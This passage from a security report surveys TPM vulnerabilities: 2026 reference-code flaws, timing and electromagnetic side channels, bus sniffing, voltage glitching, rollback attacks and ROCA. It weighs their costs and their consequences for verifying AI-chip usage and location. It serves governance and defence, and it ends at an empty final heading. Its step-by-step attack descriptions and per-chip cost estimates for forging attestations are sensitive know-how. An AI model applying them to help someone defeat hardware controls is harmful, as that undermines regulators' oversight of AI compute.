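Either flaw undermines the encrypted challenge that a certificate authority sends before certifying an attestation key, so an attacker can get a certificate for a key that is not in a TPM.

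The flaw publicly catalogued as CVE-2026-6726 is a memory-handling mistake in the TPM reference code, which stores keys and unfinished hash calculations in the same area. *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (Trusted Computing Group, 2026) explains that the code did not erase a removed key's name before reusing the space. An attacker could use the leftover name to make the TPM certify a key as its own when the private half was stored elsewhere.

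CVE-2026-6727 is a timing leak. Before encrypting a message with RSA, the sender adds padding in a fixed format, and the TPM checks this format after decryption. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 RSA OAEP Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability* (2026), the time the check takes depends on the decrypted content. An attacker who has intercepted an encrypted challenge can send the TPM altered versions of it. Each response time indicates whether the decrypted number is above or below a certain value, which narrows down the original message. Cryptographers have known of this method, called Manger's attack, since 2001.

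The Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT0010-11 Guidance* (2026) puts the number of timed decryptions needed at about one per bit recovered. If each takes 100 milliseconds, recovering all 2,048 bits of a typical padded message takes about three and a half minutes. STMicroelectronics gives a time of around two hours for its own chips.

Both attacks give the attacker an attestation key in an ordinary file, without extracting the TPM's endorsement key. The attacker also gets a genuine certificate stating that a TPM protects the attestation key, and can use that key on any computer to sign quotes containing any PCR values.

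Exploiting either flaw requires privileged access to the TPM's commands. This is an obstacle for a criminal attacking someone else's laptop, and severity scores take it into account. Intel (2026) rated CVE-2026-6726 medium, at 6.8 out of 10, while the consortium rated it high, at 8.5. Neither rating was meant for an attacker who owns the machine and has had that access since buying it.

### Advice to verifiers

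The consortium advises verifiers to plan to distrust RSA endorsement keys in general and to rely on elliptic-curve ones instead. PC TPMs have had to support elliptic curves since 2015 and to have certificates available for elliptic-curve endorsement keys since 2020. Owners of older TPMs that lack such a certificate can use the RSA key once to vouch for an elliptic-curve key, but the verifier must then take what the consortium calls a "leap of faith" that nobody was exploiting the flaw at that moment.

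Elliptic-curve cryptography is not inherently safer than RSA against timing attacks. The 2019 leaks were in elliptic-curve signatures, and the 2026 leak is in RSA decryption. In both cases the algorithm was sound, but the programmers had let its running time depend on a secret.

Verifiers who have to keep RSA keys can set a deadline for answering. If each decryption takes 100 milliseconds, an attacker who has to answer within 100 seconds can recover fewer than half the bits. The verifier must know how fast the TPM is, and the deadline must leave an honest machine enough time to answer.

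A certificate authority can protect itself against the memory flaw before anyone updates the TPM. It can switch to another procedure for certifying keys and compare two fields in the TPM's statement, which match only if the key came from outside the TPM. For the timing leak, the consortium strongly recommends revoking all attestation keys after a firmware update and issuing new certificates, because a key forged before the update would otherwise still look valid.

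### Which makers were affected

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which helps companies coordinate the disclosure of flaws, began notifying suppliers on 20 April 2026. CERT/CC's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026) lists 37 of them. On 12 August, a day after publication, their status was:

| Status | Suppliers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Affected | 2 | AMD, Intel |
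| Not affected | 4 | Meta, Ampere Computing |
| Unknown | 31 | NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Infineon, Nuvoton, STMicroelectronics |

The flaws affect much of AMD's range. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* lists Ryzen desktop processors from the 3000 to the 9000 series, Threadripper, some Epyc server processors and many embedded ones. AMD sent manufacturers most of the fixes for PCs in May and June, before the disclosure. Intel's list of processors with the memory flaw runs from eighth-generation Core to recent Core Ultra models and includes several server chips.

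"Unknown" means only that CERT/CC had no clear answer, and some of these suppliers had published one elsewhere. STMicroelectronics announced in its *Inapplicability statement of TCGVRT0010 for STSAFE-TPM products* (2026) that the memory flaw affected none of its TPMs. It also announced that the timing leak affected ten of them. For eight, including the chip from TPM-FAIL, it offered no firmware fix and recommended elliptic-curve keys and deadlines. For the two versions of the ST33TPHF2X, the fix is in firmware 1.771 and 2.771, which the July 2026 certification documents cover. Microsoft released an update for Pluton, a security processor that can serve as a PC's TPM, and its *KB5123273* refers to the memory flaw by number.

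The note includes no statement for NVIDIA and doesn't indicate which of its products might contain the code. However, in June, Infineon (2026) announced the integration of a certified TPM with Jetson Thor, NVIDIA's computing platform for robots. CERT/CC listed Infineon's status as unknown too. None of this is evidence that either company's products are vulnerable.

### Shared code and separate mistakes

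AMD's and Intel's TPMs run on different processors, but both had the same two flaws because of the reference code. An earlier flaw in that code, CVE-2025-2884, also affected AMD's firmware TPM, according to AMD's *TPM Reference Implementation*.

A fix in one TPM implementation does not always reach the others. The developers of libtpms, an open-source software TPM, had already fixed the memory flaw under a 2021 vulnerability catalogue number, but the reference code still had it five years later.

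Writing separate code does not guarantee security either. *Inapplicability of TCGVRT0009 to STSAFE-TPM products*, STMicroelectronics' response to the 2025 memory flaw, states that the company's TPMs do not rely on the reference code. Separate code protected them from that flaw, but if the chips with the RSA leak also used separate code, the company's programmers made the consortium's mistake independently.

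### Consequences for AI chips

Timing attacks suit an AI chip's owner because they need no laboratory, do not damage an expensive chip, and cost almost nothing to repeat on a thousand more. Limiting how often the chip signs would slow an attack but might not prevent it. If the signatures leaked as Intel's did and a regulator checked the chip's location every hour, within 52 days the checks would produce the 1,248 signatures needed to recover the key, and the owner would only have to time the replies. The chip's designers can prevent this by making every signature take the same time, and a governance profile could require laboratories to test for timing leaks with known keys and publish the method.

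The 2026 flaws are worse for governance because they directly enable false reports. An owner who had a certified attestation key in a file could sign a report of any amount of computing, or pass a location check by moving the key to another device. In both cases, the regulator would see a correct signature and a genuine certificate.

A common standard for AI chips would probably come with reference code, as the TPM's did. If several designers used that code, one mistake in it could make reports from all their chips unreliable at once, and a regulator could not rely on a rival's product instead. The regulator would also need to know quickly which chips contained the faulty code. CERT/CC asked TPM suppliers about this, and after almost four months it still had no clear answer for 31 of 37. An export authority could require that information before it licensed a chip for sale.

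## Physical attacks on TPMs and the computers around them

The timing attacks needed only software. An attacker who opens the computer can also probe the circuits inside the TPM, measure the chip's emissions, read the wires between it and the processor, or disturb a power supply. Researchers have done all of these, sometimes with less than $200 of equipment.

A physical attack breaks a certified claim if it defeats a protection the laboratory evaluated, with less effort than the product's grade allows. It avoids the claim if it exploits something the evaluation left to the rest of the computer. The attacker gets the secret either way, but better laboratory testing helps only against attacks that break a claim. Stopping the others requires a wider evaluation or a different design.

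### Inside the chip

At the Black Hat security conference in February 2010, Christopher Tarnovsky explained how he had broken into a chip from Infineon's SLE 66 family, which the company used in TPMs and other products. Tarnovsky, a former US Army computer-security specialist, ran a small firm called Flylogic.

CBS News' *PC Security Chip Hacked* outlines the method. Tarnovsky dissolved the chip's package in acid, removed layers of protective wire mesh, and placed a very fine needle on the wires that carry instructions inside the chip. The traffic there was unencrypted, so he could read it while the chip worked. He also had to avoid traps in the chip's software. He told Redmond Magazine (*Black Hat*, 2010) that this took him "somewhere that Infineon says you can't go".

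Tarnovsky's electron microscope was of a type that retails for around $70,000, according to LinuxSecurity's *Infineon SLE66 Chip Cracked By Expert At Black Hat Conference*. The work used up numerous chips and took six months according to most reports, or about nine according to Wilson (2010), *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip*. He then needed only about six more hours to get the licence key from an Xbox 360, which contained a related chip, according to *hacker extracts crypto key from tpm* (2010), a reposted press report.

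Infineon replied that it had known this kind of attack was possible, and that independent tests had found it would take a very high level of skill. The press reports do not name a certificate. But if evaluators had considered such an attack and rated it difficult enough, Tarnovsky's success did not contradict any certified claim.

### Listening from outside the package

In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) extracted signing keys from two products that use Infineon chips, without having to open a chip's package. He held a coil half a millimetre wide over the chip and recorded the chip's electromagnetic emissions while it signed. The setup cost about €10,000. For one product he used a better oscilloscope, which added about €30,000, but he was confident the cheaper one would have been enough.

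As in TPM-FAIL, the weak point was *k*, the one-time nonce in an ECDSA signature. To compute *k*⁻¹ for the final step, Infineon's code used Euclid's algorithm, which divides *n* by a number, then divides that number by the remainder, and so on until the remainder is zero. Anyone who knows *n* and all the quotients can work out the first divisor.

To protect against this, Infineon's programmers had the chip multiply the nonce by a random number, called a mask, and then invert the product. An attacker who recovered the product would still not have the nonce, but the mask was only 32 bits long.

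The toy signature from the timing attack shows why that was too short. There, *n* was 101, the nonce was 5 and the private key was 37. If the mask is 3, the chip inverts 15:

| Division | Quotient |
|---|---|
| 101 = 6 × 15 + 11 | 6 |
| 15 = 1 × 11 + 4 | 1 |
| 11 = 2 × 4 + 3 | 2 |
| 4 = 1 × 3 + 1 | 1 |
| 3 = 3 × 1 + 0 | 3 |

An attacker who has the quotients can run these divisions backwards from the last line and arrive at 15. The attacker then tries each possible mask and calculates the private key it would imply:

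| Mask tried | Nonce | Private key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 14 |
| 2 | 58 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 37 |

Only 37 matches the public key. A 32-bit mask has about 4.3 billion possible values, which a computer can search. The real signal gave only partial information about each quotient, so Roche also had to write a program to find the number that fit all of that information.

The mask may also explain why Moghimi and colleagues found no usable pattern in the signing times of an Infineon TPM. The total time depended on the masked number, and the mask changed with every signature. Roche had more than the total time to work with, because the coil picked up the individual divisions.

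Roche's main target was a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device for logging in to websites. Its owner cannot choose or read its keys, so he first bought a programmable smart card with a similar Infineon chip and loaded keys that he knew. The card could also check signatures, which involves no secret, so Infineon had left some protections out of that operation. This let him study the same division routine unmasked. The project took two years with long breaks, and at one point he gave it up as a failure.

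Once he had the method, he needed a few minutes of measurements on the YubiKey and about a day of computing. He estimated that better software could cut the computing to under an hour.

By Roche's count, the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations, which were at AVA_VAN.4 for TPMs and AVA_VAN.5 for the other chips. His attack would probably score in the low to mid-twenties on ENISA's current points table. AVA_VAN.5 requires a chip to resist attacks that score below 31, so the attack broke a certified claim for the YubiKey's chip.

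The evidence for TPMs is weaker. Roche bought an Infineon TPM evaluation kit after reporting the flaw, and measured the TPM only while it checked signatures. He saw a pattern with the expected number of divisions but did not extract a key, and he wrote that this could not prove the leak was exploitable. He still listed all Infineon TPMs from the SLB 96xx series as affected. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied that they were, but offered him a TPM with repaired code to test, which suggests that its TPMs had needed the repair.

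### A $2,000 attack on a certified TPM

In 2026 the researcher Roman Korkikian extracted a private key from a commercial TPM. Cyberedio's *Practical Side-Channel Key Extraction From a TPM*, which describes a training session he led, puts the cost of his equipment at about $2,000. He measured the chip's power consumption while it performed ECDH, which uses an elliptic curve to let two parties agree on a secret key over an open line. The TPM shuffled its operations to hide the key, but he overcame this with specially chosen points on the curve. He did not modify the device, and the attack left no trace.

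The description does not name the TPM, but it is almost certainly one of Nuvoton's, because the researcher, method and kind of key all match a known Nuvoton flaw. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-6923* (2026), a copy of a public vulnerability record from May 2026, credits Korkikian and Robin Muller with finding a physical side channel that reveals an ECDH key in Nuvoton's NPCT7xx TPMs. The flaw affects all firmware before version 7.2.4.0, and Nuvoton's remedy is to upgrade.

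Cyberedio describes the TPM as certified against physical attack but gives no grade or certificate number, and the vulnerability record doesn't mention certification, so it is unclear whether the certificate covered the affected firmware. If it did, and the certificate used the TPM profile, the attack probably broke a certified claim, since leakage is one of the profile's listed threats. An attack by one expert with such cheap equipment, a few chips and no confidential documents would reach the required 25 points only if repeating it took an expert more than a month.

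The official severity is nevertheless low, at 3.8 out of 10. Intruder's *CVE-2026-6923* (2026) splits this into 3.6 for impact and 0.2 for exploitability. The impact part is moderate because the attacker learns a secret but does not alter data or disable anything. The scoring formula calculates exploitability by multiplying a constant by a factor for each obstacle:

> 8.22 × 0.20 (physical access) × 0.44 (high complexity) × 0.27 (high privileges) × 0.85 (no other user involved) ≈ 0.17

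An owner has the physical access and the privileges from the start.

The flaw could also matter more to verifiers than its score indicates. A TPM with an elliptic-curve endorsement key uses ECDH to decrypt a certificate authority's challenge. The Trusted Computing Group recommended in August 2026 that these keys replace RSA ones. It is unclear from the record whether the leak extends to endorsement keys. If it does, the owner of a TPM with old firmware could copy the key that proves the TPM is genuine.

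### Reading the wires on the circuit board

A discrete TPM sends its answers to the processor over wires on the circuit board. SCRT's *Privilege escalation through TPM Sniffing when BitLocker PIN is enabled* (2024) says attacks on this link succeed because the traffic is unencrypted and slow enough for inexpensive equipment to record.

In 2021 a company hired the Dolos Group, a security consultancy, to test its network. As Schneier on Security's *Defeating Microsoft's Trusted Platform Module* (2021) recounts, the testers were given a new Lenovo laptop with the company's standard protections, but no passwords or other information. They recorded the BitLocker key as the TPM released it during startup, decrypted the disk and planted a back door in a copy of the system. The laptop's VPN software connected automatically, which let them into the company's network. *Understanding TPM Sniffing Attacks*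 quotes the Dolos Group's estimate that a prepared attacker could do all this in less than 30 minutes, without soldering.

The TPM worked as designed. The laptop had started an unaltered copy of Windows, so the measurements were correct and the TPM released the key. The attack fell outside the TPM's certified claims because the evaluation doesn't cover the wires or whether the computer uses encrypted sessions.

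Microsoft advises users to set a startup PIN, without which the TPM will not release the key. This stops a thief who does not know the PIN, but not an employee who knows it and wants more control over a company laptop than the company allows. That employee is in much the same position as the owner of a restricted AI chip.

The problem also affects Linux. In 2026 Per Idenfeldt Okuyama and Sam Eizad used a fairly cheap logic analyser to read the disk key of a Moxa UC-1222A, an industrial computer that runs Linux. SecHub's *Hacking a Linux device with TPM + LUKS encryption* suggests that this was the first public attack of its kind on Linux. However, *TPM Sniffing Attacks Against Non-Bitlocker Targets* (Wetzels, 2022) had already discussed the risk to systems other than BitLocker.

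The Moxa flaw has a severity of 6.8, according to vuln.today's *CVE-2026-0714* (2026). It scores much higher than the Nuvoton flaw because the attack is simple, requires no privileges and gives the attacker control of the data. Moxa responded by encrypting the traffic, but NVD's *CVE-2026-9266* reports that an omission in the setup made the encryption ineffective, so an attacker could still read the key.

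An attacker can also alter the traffic. *faulTPM* (Jacob, Werling and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work by Winter and Dietrich, who used active attacks on the wires to get around the TPM's chain of trust. This is worse for a verifier than a stolen disk key, because a TPM that receives false measurements will sign them.

### A voltage attack on AMD's firmware TPM

A firmware TPM runs inside the main processor, so it has no such wires to tap. Jacob and colleagues instead attacked the small security processor that runs AMD's firmware TPM.

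At startup, this security processor checks that the key used to verify its firmware is AMD's. The researchers replaced the key and the firmware in the computer's flash memory with their own, then briefly lowered the supply voltage during the check. When the timing was right, the processor wrongly accepted their key. Some of the researchers had earlier used this method, known as glitching, against AMD's server processors.

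The researchers' firmware then extracted a value derived from a secret unique to each processor. AMD's TPM uses that secret to encrypt its stored data, which sits in ordinary flash memory on the circuit board. With the extracted value, the researchers could decrypt everything the TPM had stored, regardless of any passwords or boot measurements meant to protect it. The stored data includes the seeds from which a TPM derives its keys, so an owner could probably also forge attestations, though the researchers did not test this.

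They demonstrated the attack on a Lenovo laptop and two AMD desktop processors, one from the Zen 2 generation and one from Zen 3. The parts cost about $195, more than half of it for test probes. With practice, the team needed two to three hours for a new device. Later attacks on the same device took about 15 minutes, because its secret never changes. An attacker could therefore extract the secret before the computer reached its buyer and use it later.

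The attack also removed the TPM's limit on guessing PINs. BitLocker's own protection slows guessing on a graphics card to about 1,000 PINs a second, so trying every six-digit PIN takes about 17 minutes. A long passphrase would still protect the disk.

Jacob and colleagues expected no fix for existing processors, because the flaw is in the hardware and in permanent startup code. Their attack did not disprove any claim certified under the TPM profile, since firmware TPMs generally have no certificate against it. They thought a firmware TPM was safer than a discrete one for disk encryption without a PIN, because reading the wires to a discrete TPM is easier than glitching a processor, but they preferred discrete TPMs for most other uses.

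### Resetting the count of wrong guesses

According to Microsoft, a TPM by default locks after 32 wrong PINs and then allows one more guess every ten minutes. At that rate, trying all one million six-digit PINs would take about 19 years.

A firmware TPM has to keep its count of failed guesses while the computer is off, and it stores this count in the same flash memory as its other data. The data is encrypted, so an attacker cannot change the count. But unless something prevents it, the attacker can carry out a rollback attack by copying the whole memory, using up the allowed guesses, then writing the old copy back and starting again.

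Many newer computers defend against this with a counter in the flash chip that can only go up. The processor compares the counter with a value in the stored data and rejects an old copy. Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026), in *Hello Again*, tested nine computers and found three ways past the defence:

- **AMD processors with counters:** the firmware told the counter to go up but never checked that it had. A small circuit board between the processor and the flash chip could block the command and report success.
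- **Flash chips from Winbond:** a voltage glitch made them reveal the key that signs the counter's value, in about a second. Intel's firmware used the same starting value for this key at every boot, so on an Intel laptop one glitch was enough for good.
- **Two AMD desktops without counters:** the researchers simply wrote the old copy back.

The board used a microcontroller that costs about $5, but the researchers had to unsolder the flash chip to install the board. They then automated PIN entry and restarts. BitLocker allowed 32 guesses per restart, while Windows Hello, which unlocks Windows after startup, allowed five.

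| PIN | Longest search with the documented lockout | Longest search with rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Four digits, Windows Hello | 69 days | 40 hours |
| Six digits, Windows Hello | 19 years | 168 days |
| Six digits, BitLocker | 19 years | 20 days |
| Eight digits, BitLocker | 1,903 years | 6 years |

The researchers calculated these times from the speeds they measured. In the BitLocker test, they started close to the correct PIN and reached it on the 236th attempt, after just under seven minutes. The 19 years is Microsoft's documented figure, but the laptop in the test cleared only one failed attempt every two hours, so guessing its PIN should have taken up to 228 years.

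The attack defeated promised protections, although it did not involve any Common Criteria claim. Microsoft requires rollback protection on many Windows computers, and Winbond's data sheet repeats the industry standard's requirement that the counter take power glitches into account. AMD confirmed its flaw on 17 November 2026 and planned most of the fixes by February 2027, according to The Hacker News' *New Attack Bypasses TPM Lockout to Crack Windows Hello and BitLocker PINs* (2026). The Winbond flaw is in the chip itself, so Werling and colleagues think only new hardware can remove it.

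### One machine at a time

In 2010, Infineon's Joerg Borchert gave Tarnovsky a reply that is still the main defence of the TPM: "The risk is manageable, and you are just attacking one computer." The Trusted Computing Group added that it had never claimed physical attacks were impossible for someone with enough time, equipment and money.

This is a good reply for the TPM's usual purpose. Each TPM has its own keys, so breaking one doesn't help an attacker break the next, and a thief must first get hold of the right laptop. Roche made a similar point about his own attack. He advised people to keep using vulnerable YubiKeys because they still protect against fake login pages, which are a far more common danger. The Hacker News found that neither the paper nor the manufacturers' notices mentioned rollback attacks outside the laboratory.

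The reply is weaker when an attacker has many devices, because most of the work goes into the first one.

| Attack | Equipment | Learning the attack | Each further device | Certified claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing inside the Infineon chip | Microscope, about $70,000 | Six to nine months | About six hours | Possibly intact |
| Emissions from the YubiKey's chip | €10,000 to €40,000 | Two years, with breaks | Minutes of access, up to a day of computing | Broken |
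| Power use of the Nuvoton TPM | About $2,000 | Not stated | Not stated | Probably broken |
| Wires in the Lenovo laptop | Relatively cheap | Tools were already public | Under 30 minutes | Avoided |
| Voltage glitch on AMD processors | About $195 | Not stated | Two to three hours | None under the TPM profile |
| Rollback on the Intel laptop | Board with a $5 microcontroller | Not stated | Up to 20 days for a six-digit PIN | None under the TPM profile |

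Microsoft's guidance for BitLocker distinguishes an "opportunistic" attacker, who avoids destructive methods, from a "targeted" one, who has plenty of time and "will open the case, will solder". A company that wants to escape the controls on its own AI chips is a targeted attacker that also legally possesses the chips.

### When the attacker owns thousands of chips

None of these experiments involved an AI chip, so their costs are only a rough guide. If extracting an AI chip's key took three hours, as on AMD's processors, and the engineer cost $200 an hour, the labour would add $600, or 2 percent, to the cost of a $30,000 chip. Ten engineers could process a thousand chips in about eight weeks. The labour would add 10 percent only if each extraction took 15 hours.

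An owner with thousands of chips can also ruin some while learning to attack them. If a designer put the same security block into an inexpensive product that lets users load their own keys, an attacker could develop the attack on that product, as Roche did with a smart card, and use the AI chips only at the end.

Tarnovsky and Roche each worked for a very small firm. A state could hire many such specialists, buy better microscopes and attack several parts of the design at once. It could also have resellers extract keys before delivery.

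Unlike a thief, an owner who wants to cheat a location check needs the chip to survive the attack, because the plan is to put the key in a decoy at the approved address while the chip goes on computing somewhere else. This makes acid and needles less attractive than coils, power measurements and glitches. The wiring in a leading AI chip is also much finer than in the chip that Tarnovsky probed, so it is harder to reach one wire without damaging others.

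Rollback is a particular danger for expiring licences. An owner could copy the chip's stored data when a licence is new, use up the licensed computing and then restore the copy. If the chip keeps its meter reading in outside memory, its designers need a counter that the owner cannot reset, and firmware that checks every increase. Pairing the memory with the chip can also make a failed memory chip impossible to replace. When the flash chip on Werling and colleagues' Framework laptop failed, the processor would not accept a replacement, and the manufacturer's only remedy was a new circuit board. On an AI server, the same fault in a cheap memory chip could make a processor worth tens of thousands of dollars unusable.

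## What deployed TPMs show about hidden flaws and repair

Researchers usually begin timing and physical attacks with a few devices, but some flaws become visible only when someone compares thousands of keys, dozens of firmware versions or the certificates of a whole industry. Three of the main studies of this kind come from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic. Petr Svenda worked on all three, so they are not fully independent.

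### A shortcut in Infineon's prime numbers

An RSA public key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes has the private key. A small chip needs a long time to find large primes by trial and error, so Infineon's cryptographic library used a shortcut. In October 2017, *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, by Nemec, Sys and colleagues, showed that the shortcut made many of the keys breakable. The flaw became known as ROCA, after the paper's title. The researchers worked out the library's method without seeing its code, from odd patterns in the remainders when they divided Infineon keys by small primes.

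The library built every prime p in this form:

> p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

M is the product of the first several primes (2 × 3 × 5 × 7 and so on) and is the same for all keys of a given length. Only k and a are random. The formula ensures that none of those small primes divides p, which avoids many failed attempts to find a prime but leaves far fewer primes to choose from. In a 512-bit key, each prime is 256 bits long, yet k and a supply only 99 bits of randomness.

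In a toy version, M is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. Primes above 7 can leave 48 different remainders when divided by 210, but powers of 65537 leave only 12: 1, 17, 47, 79, 83, 109, 121, 143, 151, 167, 169 and 173. Suppose the library generates the primes 227 (remainder 17) and 293 (remainder 83). The public number is 227 × 293 = 66,511, which leaves a remainder of 151, also on the list because multiplying two powers of 65537 gives another power of 65537.

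An ordinary key would pass this toy test one time in four. With the real M, an ordinary 512-bit key has about a 1 in 2^154 chance of passing. The test takes microseconds and needs only the public key. Nemec and colleagues ran it on 3 million keys from the library and 1 million from OpenSSL with no errors.

The attacker breaks a key by guessing the remainder of one prime. A method by the mathematician Don Coppersmith then finds the rest of the prime, if the remainder gives at least half of the prime's bits. With the full M, a 2,048-bit key would take about 2^255 guesses. But the full M gives more information than Coppersmith's method needs, so the researchers dropped some of its factors. In the toy version, dropping the 7 reduces M to 30 and the possible remainders from 12 to 4. For the real key, dropping factors reduced the number of guesses to about 2^34, each taking roughly a fifth of a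 second.

### The price of a private key

| Key length | Longest time on one processor core | Highest cost on rented Amazon servers, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 2 hours | $0.06 |
| 1,024 bits | 97 days | $76 |
| 2,048 bits | 141 years | $40,305 |
| 3,072 bits | 2.8 × 10^25 years | Out of reach |
| 4,096 bits | 1.3 × 10^9 years | Out of reach |

On average the attack takes half as long and costs half as much. It divides easily among machines, so a thousand cores would break any 2,048-bit key within about 51 days. An attacker who already owned the computers would pay less than $1,000 for electricity. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange soon made the attack 5 to 25 percent faster, according to SecurityWeek.

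The 3,072-bit keys are stronger than the 4,096-bit ones because the library used the same M for 3,072-bit keys as for 2,048-bit keys. That M is 95 percent as long as the primes in a 2,048-bit key, but only 63 percent as long as those in a 3,072-bit key. The library used a larger M for 4,096-bit keys.

TPM version 1.2 supports only 2,048-bit RSA keys. Nemec and colleagues tested 41 laptop models with TPMs and found that ten produced weak keys. That sample is too small to estimate the share of weak TPMs worldwide. A TPM creates its own attestation keys, so the owner of one of those ten models could have paid about $20,000 to compute an attestation key and then signed any report with it.

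Nemec and colleagues traced the library to 2012 or earlier, while *TPMScan* (Svenda, Dufka and colleagues, 2024) dates the method to 2004. The flaw therefore survived for between 5 and 13 years, in products with FIPS 140-2 certificates and Common Criteria certificates as high as EAL5+. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) links the flaw directly to 16 Common Criteria certificates and identifies another 119 that refer to those, though a reference doesn't prove that a product contains the faulty code. Infineon supplied the library only in compiled form, even for certification. An evaluator who confirmed that the numbers were prime and that the random number generator worked would have found nothing wrong.

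### Estonia's identity cards

Estonians use their identity cards to log in to public and private services and to sign documents. About 800,000 of the cards contained the flawed library.

Nemec and colleagues told Infineon about the flaw in early February 2017. On 20 June an Austrian health-services provider sent European Union governments a memo about it. The memo named two affected card products and the company that had assembled them, but not Infineon. Estonia's card used a different certified chip with the same library, and the Estonian government did not recognize the danger. Janovsky and colleagues later retraced the search from the products in the memo and found more than a hundred related certificates, but not Estonia's. They could find it only by starting from every chip that contained that version of the library.

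The researchers told the Estonian authorities about the problem on 30 August. Cybernetica, an Estonian company whose engineers helped with the repair, estimated that replacing the cards would take at least a year. Estonia required each card to generate its own keys, so the engineers could not load safe keys from outside. The chip also supported elliptic-curve cryptography, which the flaw did not affect, so the engineers switched the cards to that.

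Drawing on interviews with 41 experts, Valtna-Dvořák (2020) explains in *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification* that revoking all the Estonian ID cards at once would have disrupted health services, taxes and financial transactions. The police still saw no reason to suspend the cards when a summary of the ROCA research came out, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card*.

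The update appeared on 25 October, and mass updating began on 31 October but immediately ran into technical problems, according to the authority's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017). Cybernetica attributes the main difficulty to an update system that could not handle so many cards at once. On 3 November, after the full paper was out, the police suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards, which owners could restore by updating them. By the end of March 2018, owners had renewed 494,000 cards, or 95 percent of those in electronic use, according to *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018). The government then revoked the certificates of nearly 300,000 other cards, most of them not used electronically for a year.

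The authority's review of the case, *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), credits the remote update system, the option to suspend certificates, and the spare cryptographic code on the cards. Other countries revoked their affected certificates outright. The authority puts the number of affected chips worldwide at a billion or more, while Nemec and colleagues had estimated at least tens of millions.

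### Comparing 78 versions of TPM firmware

For TPMScan, Svenda and colleagues spent seven years collecting data from TPMs in volunteers' PCs, university computers and a test cluster. Their sample covers 78 firmware versions from AMD, Infineon, Intel, Microsoft, Nuvoton and STMicroelectronics.

The more extensive of their two programs had each TPM create 1,000 keys and 1,000 signatures of each main type, and timed the operations. It made the test keys copyable so that it could export the private keys from the TPM. Using these keys, the researchers calculated the nonce behind each elliptic-curve signature for 45 firmware versions.

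In three versions of Intel's firmware TPM, the last 32 bits of every nonce were the same. The elliptic-curve keys are 256 bits long, so eight signatures leak about as many bits as the key contains, and recovering the key took nine. The earlier TPM-FAIL attack needed more than 1,200 timed signings on Intel's TPM, but this attack needs no timing. Anyone with nine old signatures can compute the key, even if the owner has since updated the firmware. A company that had stored nine attestation reports signed with such a key could have forged new ones.

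Later Intel versions do not have the flaw. Intel never announced it, and Svenda and colleagues could not tell whether the company had fixed it quietly or by accident.

Svenda and colleagues also found unreported leaks in Nuvoton's TPMs. In three early versions, ordinary ECDSA signatures did not leak information through timing, but the two other types of elliptic-curve signature did. A later version, which had a Common Criteria certificate, always set the first bit of the nonce to 1 in one type of signature. One known bit is too little for a practical attack, but they argue that the evaluation should have caught the flaw.

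The RSA key generation method changed three times in Intel's firmware and twice in Infineon's. The researchers saw no such changes at the other makers with several firmware versions in the sample. They collected 85 certification documents for TPM 2.0 products, and those they checked did not explain how the cryptographic code had changed in response to known flaws.

The comparison also suggested that Infineon had generated endorsement keys on separate equipment at the factory. Nemec and colleagues had warned that an attacker could break a TPM's endorsement key and use it to vouch for keys made elsewhere. But the two endorsement keys that Svenda and colleagues had from TPMs with the ROCA flaw did not show the flaw's pattern. Using separate equipment seems to have protected the most important key from a mistake in the chip's own code.

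This kind of testing can only find flaws that affect keys, signatures or running times, and it may not reveal their cause. For example, AMD's TPM on the Pluton security processor was slower than AMD's earlier TPMs at almost everything except creating RSA keys. The researchers suspect that AMD creates those keys outside Pluton, where they may be less well protected, but could not confirm it.

### Do higher grades mean fewer flaws?

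Janovsky and colleagues wrote software that collects Common Criteria and FIPS 140 documents and extracts the product names, versions and grades. Their published statistics cover 5,356 Common Criteria certificates, of which 1,631 were active. The software matched the product names to entries in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of known flaws. The researchers checked a sample of these matches and found that 89 percent were correct.

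The researchers found 3,114 vulnerabilities in 362 certified products, about 7 percent of the total. That is a low estimate, because the software could match only 684 products to the vulnerability database. More than half of those had a known vulnerability, but that share is probably too high, since a product is more likely to appear in the database once somebody has reported a flaw in it. About 59 percent of the vulnerabilities became public after certification.

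The researchers calculated rank correlations to test whether stricter evaluation goes with better security. A value of −1 would mean that a higher grade always goes with fewer or milder flaws, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Grade | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| EAL | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| AVA_VAN | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |

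Products with higher AVA_VAN grades had almost as many known flaws as others, but the flaws were somewhat less severe. Janovsky and colleagues call the relationship between grade and severity strong. That seems generous, since the correlation is −0.34, and squaring it shows that the grade accounts for only about 12 percent of the variation in severity ranks.

Even this may not be an effect of certification. Researchers examine some products far more closely than others, and flaws in unexamined products stay unknown. Complicated products such as operating systems have more places for mistakes than simple ones, and they tend to receive different grades. Severity scores are also lower for attacks that need physical access, so products that face mainly physical attacks look safer.

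The researchers excluded smart cards, which closely resemble discrete TPMs, from these calculations. They found only two distinct smart card vulnerabilities, ROCA and a flaw in the chip of a Google security key, because the smart card industry rarely reports to the database. EUCLEAK, the later attack on Infineon's signatures, suggests that such a count can miss a lot.

A maker can also narrow what the laboratory examines. One network camera was certified on the assumption that no attacker could reach the local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the camera's network connection. Janovsky and colleagues also read 25 maintenance reports on certified products with newly found vulnerabilities. One maker had left a vulnerable feature in place and told users to keep it off. Another took three years to fix three flaws that were public before certification. Several reports dismissed flaws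 as outside the evaluation, with the reasons given only in confidential documents.

### Getting a repair onto a PC

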